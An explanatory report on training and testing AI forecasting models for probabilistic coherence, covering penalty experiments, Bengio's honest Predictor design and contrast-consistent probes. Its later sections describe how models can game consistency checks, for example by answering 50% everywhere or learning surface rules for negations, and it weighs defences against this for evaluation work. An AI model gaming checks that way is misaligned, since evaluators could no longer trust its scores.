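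*WIND* describes a way to conserve dry air without retraining. Its model turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps. At each step, the researchers compared the mass of dry air with its starting value and nudged the forecast to reduce the difference. Over 14 days, forecasts with and without this correction were about equally accurate. This is unsurprising if the dry-air drift is as small as in the models that Kasteleyn and colleagues tested, since a small violation may account for only a small part of the error. The correction also did not enforce a separate budget for rainfall, where Sha and colleagues saw large gains.

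### Penalising contradictions in training

In a series of experiments published in September 2026, Dragonevskiy trained language models to avoid giving a bettor a guaranteed profit. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It answered questions about statements and their negations, and about the same statement in a Russian and an English format. If p and q are the probabilities of a statement and its negation, the profit is |p + q − 1|/2. If p and p′ are the answers in the two formats, it is |p − p′|/2. The training minimised

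task loss + λ × profit + μ × (p − t)².

The task loss rewards correct answers to factual questions, and the constants λ and μ set the strength of the other two terms. The last term improves calibration and applies only to statements whose truth the experimenter knows. The value of t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

The first experiment had no calibration term. The penalty reduced the median profit on negations to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a model trained on the facts alone, but two of the four runs collapsed. In those two, accuracy fell to chance on chains of comparisons, such as inferring that A is taller than C when A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but mostly unrelated to the truth.

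Adding the calibration term largely solved the problem. These are averages over ten runs, with a later experiment that left out the penalty in the third column:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and calibration | Facts, calibration and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | – | 84.8% |
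| Accuracy on chains | 73.0% | 94.0% | – | 91.4% |

The penalty removed nearly all the contradictions between statements and their negations, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy. The model trained with the penalty was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on facts alone, a difference about half the typical variation between runs. Training on facts alone raised accuracy by 28 points, while contradictions became slightly more common. Chandak and colleagues, in contrast, found that training a model on the outcomes of real events made it more consistent. Accuracy and coherence can therefore improve together, but improving one doesn't reliably improve the other.

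The third column also separates the effects of calibration and the penalty. Calibration alone removed more than half of the profit on negations, because knowing that a statement is true means knowing that its negation is false. It didn't reduce the differences between formats, so the penalty accounts for that reduction.

One of four runs collapsed when Dragonevskiy applied the method to a model with seven billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker penalty and, separately, a stronger calibration term. None of the four new runs collapsed, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved. The method also made Phi-3.5, a model from another family, more coherent without reducing its accuracy.

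Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) used training to reduce another kind of incoherence, violations of the rule that a current prediction should equal the average of later ones. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty, but only alongside other training signals, since coherence doesn't determine which beliefs a model should hold.

### A training target that includes evidence

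LawZero, a non-profit laboratory founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to train a model towards one particular set of coherent probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design. The model, called the Predictor, should approximate the Bayesian posterior

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· given Dₙ),

where P₀ contains the probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. The training objective measures how far the Predictor is from Pₙ. Potash describes it as penalising inconsistent probabilities for the possible explanations of the data and as having the posterior as its only minimum. An answer of 50% to everything would therefore incur a loss unless the evidence supported it, whereas a pure coherence penalty on negations would not detect it.

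If a newspaper reports that a factory will close, the training data should record that the newspaper made this claim, not that the factory will close. The Predictor must then infer whether the claim is true. This might reduce the problem Dragonevskiy identified in models that imitate text, whose answers can vary with the style of the question because different authors believe different things.

The Predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations, so if the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect that fast direct answers may be incoherent and intend the averaging to help.

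Bengio and colleagues also argue that a Predictor is unlikely to hide a serious danger, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible Predictors, and that training wouldn't favour them because it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely, under assumptions about the training and about how rare such Predictors are. The proof measures danger relative to Pₙ, which they acknowledge can be mistaken if the data are insufficient or the initial probabilities are poor. The paper sets requirements for preparing the data but doesn't supply a finished method, so it is still unknown whether the design works in practice.

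### Looking for truth inside a model

A coherence rule can also serve as a way to search for what a model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search. They took yes-or-no questions, wrote each one out with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and recorded the model's internal activity for both. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to turn this activity into probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the two versions are true. It minimises

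(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term of the loss penalizes pairs of probabilities that don't sum to one. The second penalizes answering 0.5 to both, which would add 0.25 to the loss. The probe is trained without labels showing which answers are correct. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features satisfy the same condition. Suppose a probe ignores truth and detects whether a question mentions an animal. If it does, the probe gives the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0; otherwise, it does the reverse. Every pair sums to one and every answer is confident, so the loss is zero. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, their probe tended to sort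 the prompts by that word.

Even a probe that separates true from false answers can label them the wrong way round, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves a perfect score unchanged. The rule doesn't favour truth over any other feature that divides the questions in two, so the probe's early success depended on truth being prominent in the model's internal activity in those tests. The models in Dragonevskiy's second kind of collapse were also confident and consistent without being right.

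### When passing a check stops being evidence

Suppose 90% of accurate models and 30% of inaccurate ones pass a consistency check. Passing triples the odds that a model is accurate. If developers train every model to pass, and 99% of each group does, passing no longer changes the odds. Failing would still prove that a model made an error, but few models would fail.

The simplest way for a model to pass consistency checks without forecasting well is to answer 50% to every question, which satisfies all three rules that Paleka and colleagues used in the ArbitrageForecaster experiments. A model can also learn a procedure for one kind of question. For example, it can recognise the words "it is not the case that" and subtract its answer to the original statement from one.

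When a correction is applied to finished answers, a tester can avoid part of the problem by measuring violations before the correction. FutureSearch does this by scoring agents on the size of the revisions they need. This is harder when the correction is built into training. If FuXi's raw rainfall forecast doubled everywhere, the correction would halve it and the training loss would not change. The raw violation would then be large even though the final forecast was no worse.

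### Defences and their limits

Testers can hold some rules back from training and check whether the model becomes more coherent on them anyway. After training on negations and question formats, Dragonevskiy's model also became more coherent on chains of comparisons, for which the profit fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. The first experiment found no clear change from the untrained model on conjunctions. Phi-3.5 was also tested on a negation phrase that hadn't appeared in training. The profit rose from almost zero to 0.0052, still far below the 0.126 of a model trained without the penalty, so most of the improvement carried over. But the test used only one new phrase, in questions built from the same kinds of template. A held-out rule also loses its value as a test if developers repeatedly use the results to choose between models.

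Drawing rules at random makes it harder to prepare a model for a particular check, although a model can still learn all the rules if the list is public. Paleka and colleagues suggest random drawing mainly as an efficient way to train on many rules at once. Both they and Andrews also suggest having a second model write the questions that the first is most likely to answer inconsistently.

Dragonevskiy tested a simple version of this idea with a small network that chose where to bet. Four of the eight options were genuine pairs and four were decoys with a false logical link, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network learned to put about 75% of its stakes on the genuine pairs, up from 50%, without being told which they were. Training the language model against this network made it about as coherent as training it against the exact best bets, but accuracy on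 chains of comparisons was only 73.5%. In ordinary text, where nobody has verified the logical links, a network that looks for large contradictions could also find badly written questions.

Asking linked questions in separate sessions stops a model from adjusting its answers to fit each other. When the questions shared a session, Andrews and Sarkar's main model looked almost fully coherent. But even with separate sessions, a system can still generate the linked questions itself, as ArbitrageForecaster does.

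None of these defences detects answers that are coherent but wrong. A tester can catch vague answers by also measuring confidence, for example with a score that is 0 for a probability of 50% and 1 for certainty, but this doesn't catch confident mistakes. Before any of this training, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had a median profit close to zero, but Dragonevskiy found that it gave probabilities near 0% or 100% for nearly everything. On comparisons of mountain heights, which the model had apparently not learned, its median profit was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5.

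Questions with known answers can expose both faults, and the calibration term in Dragonevskiy's training relies on them. Nobody can check distant forecasts yet, so the tester must use other questions with known answers and assume that a model that is reliable on those is also reliable on the forecasts.
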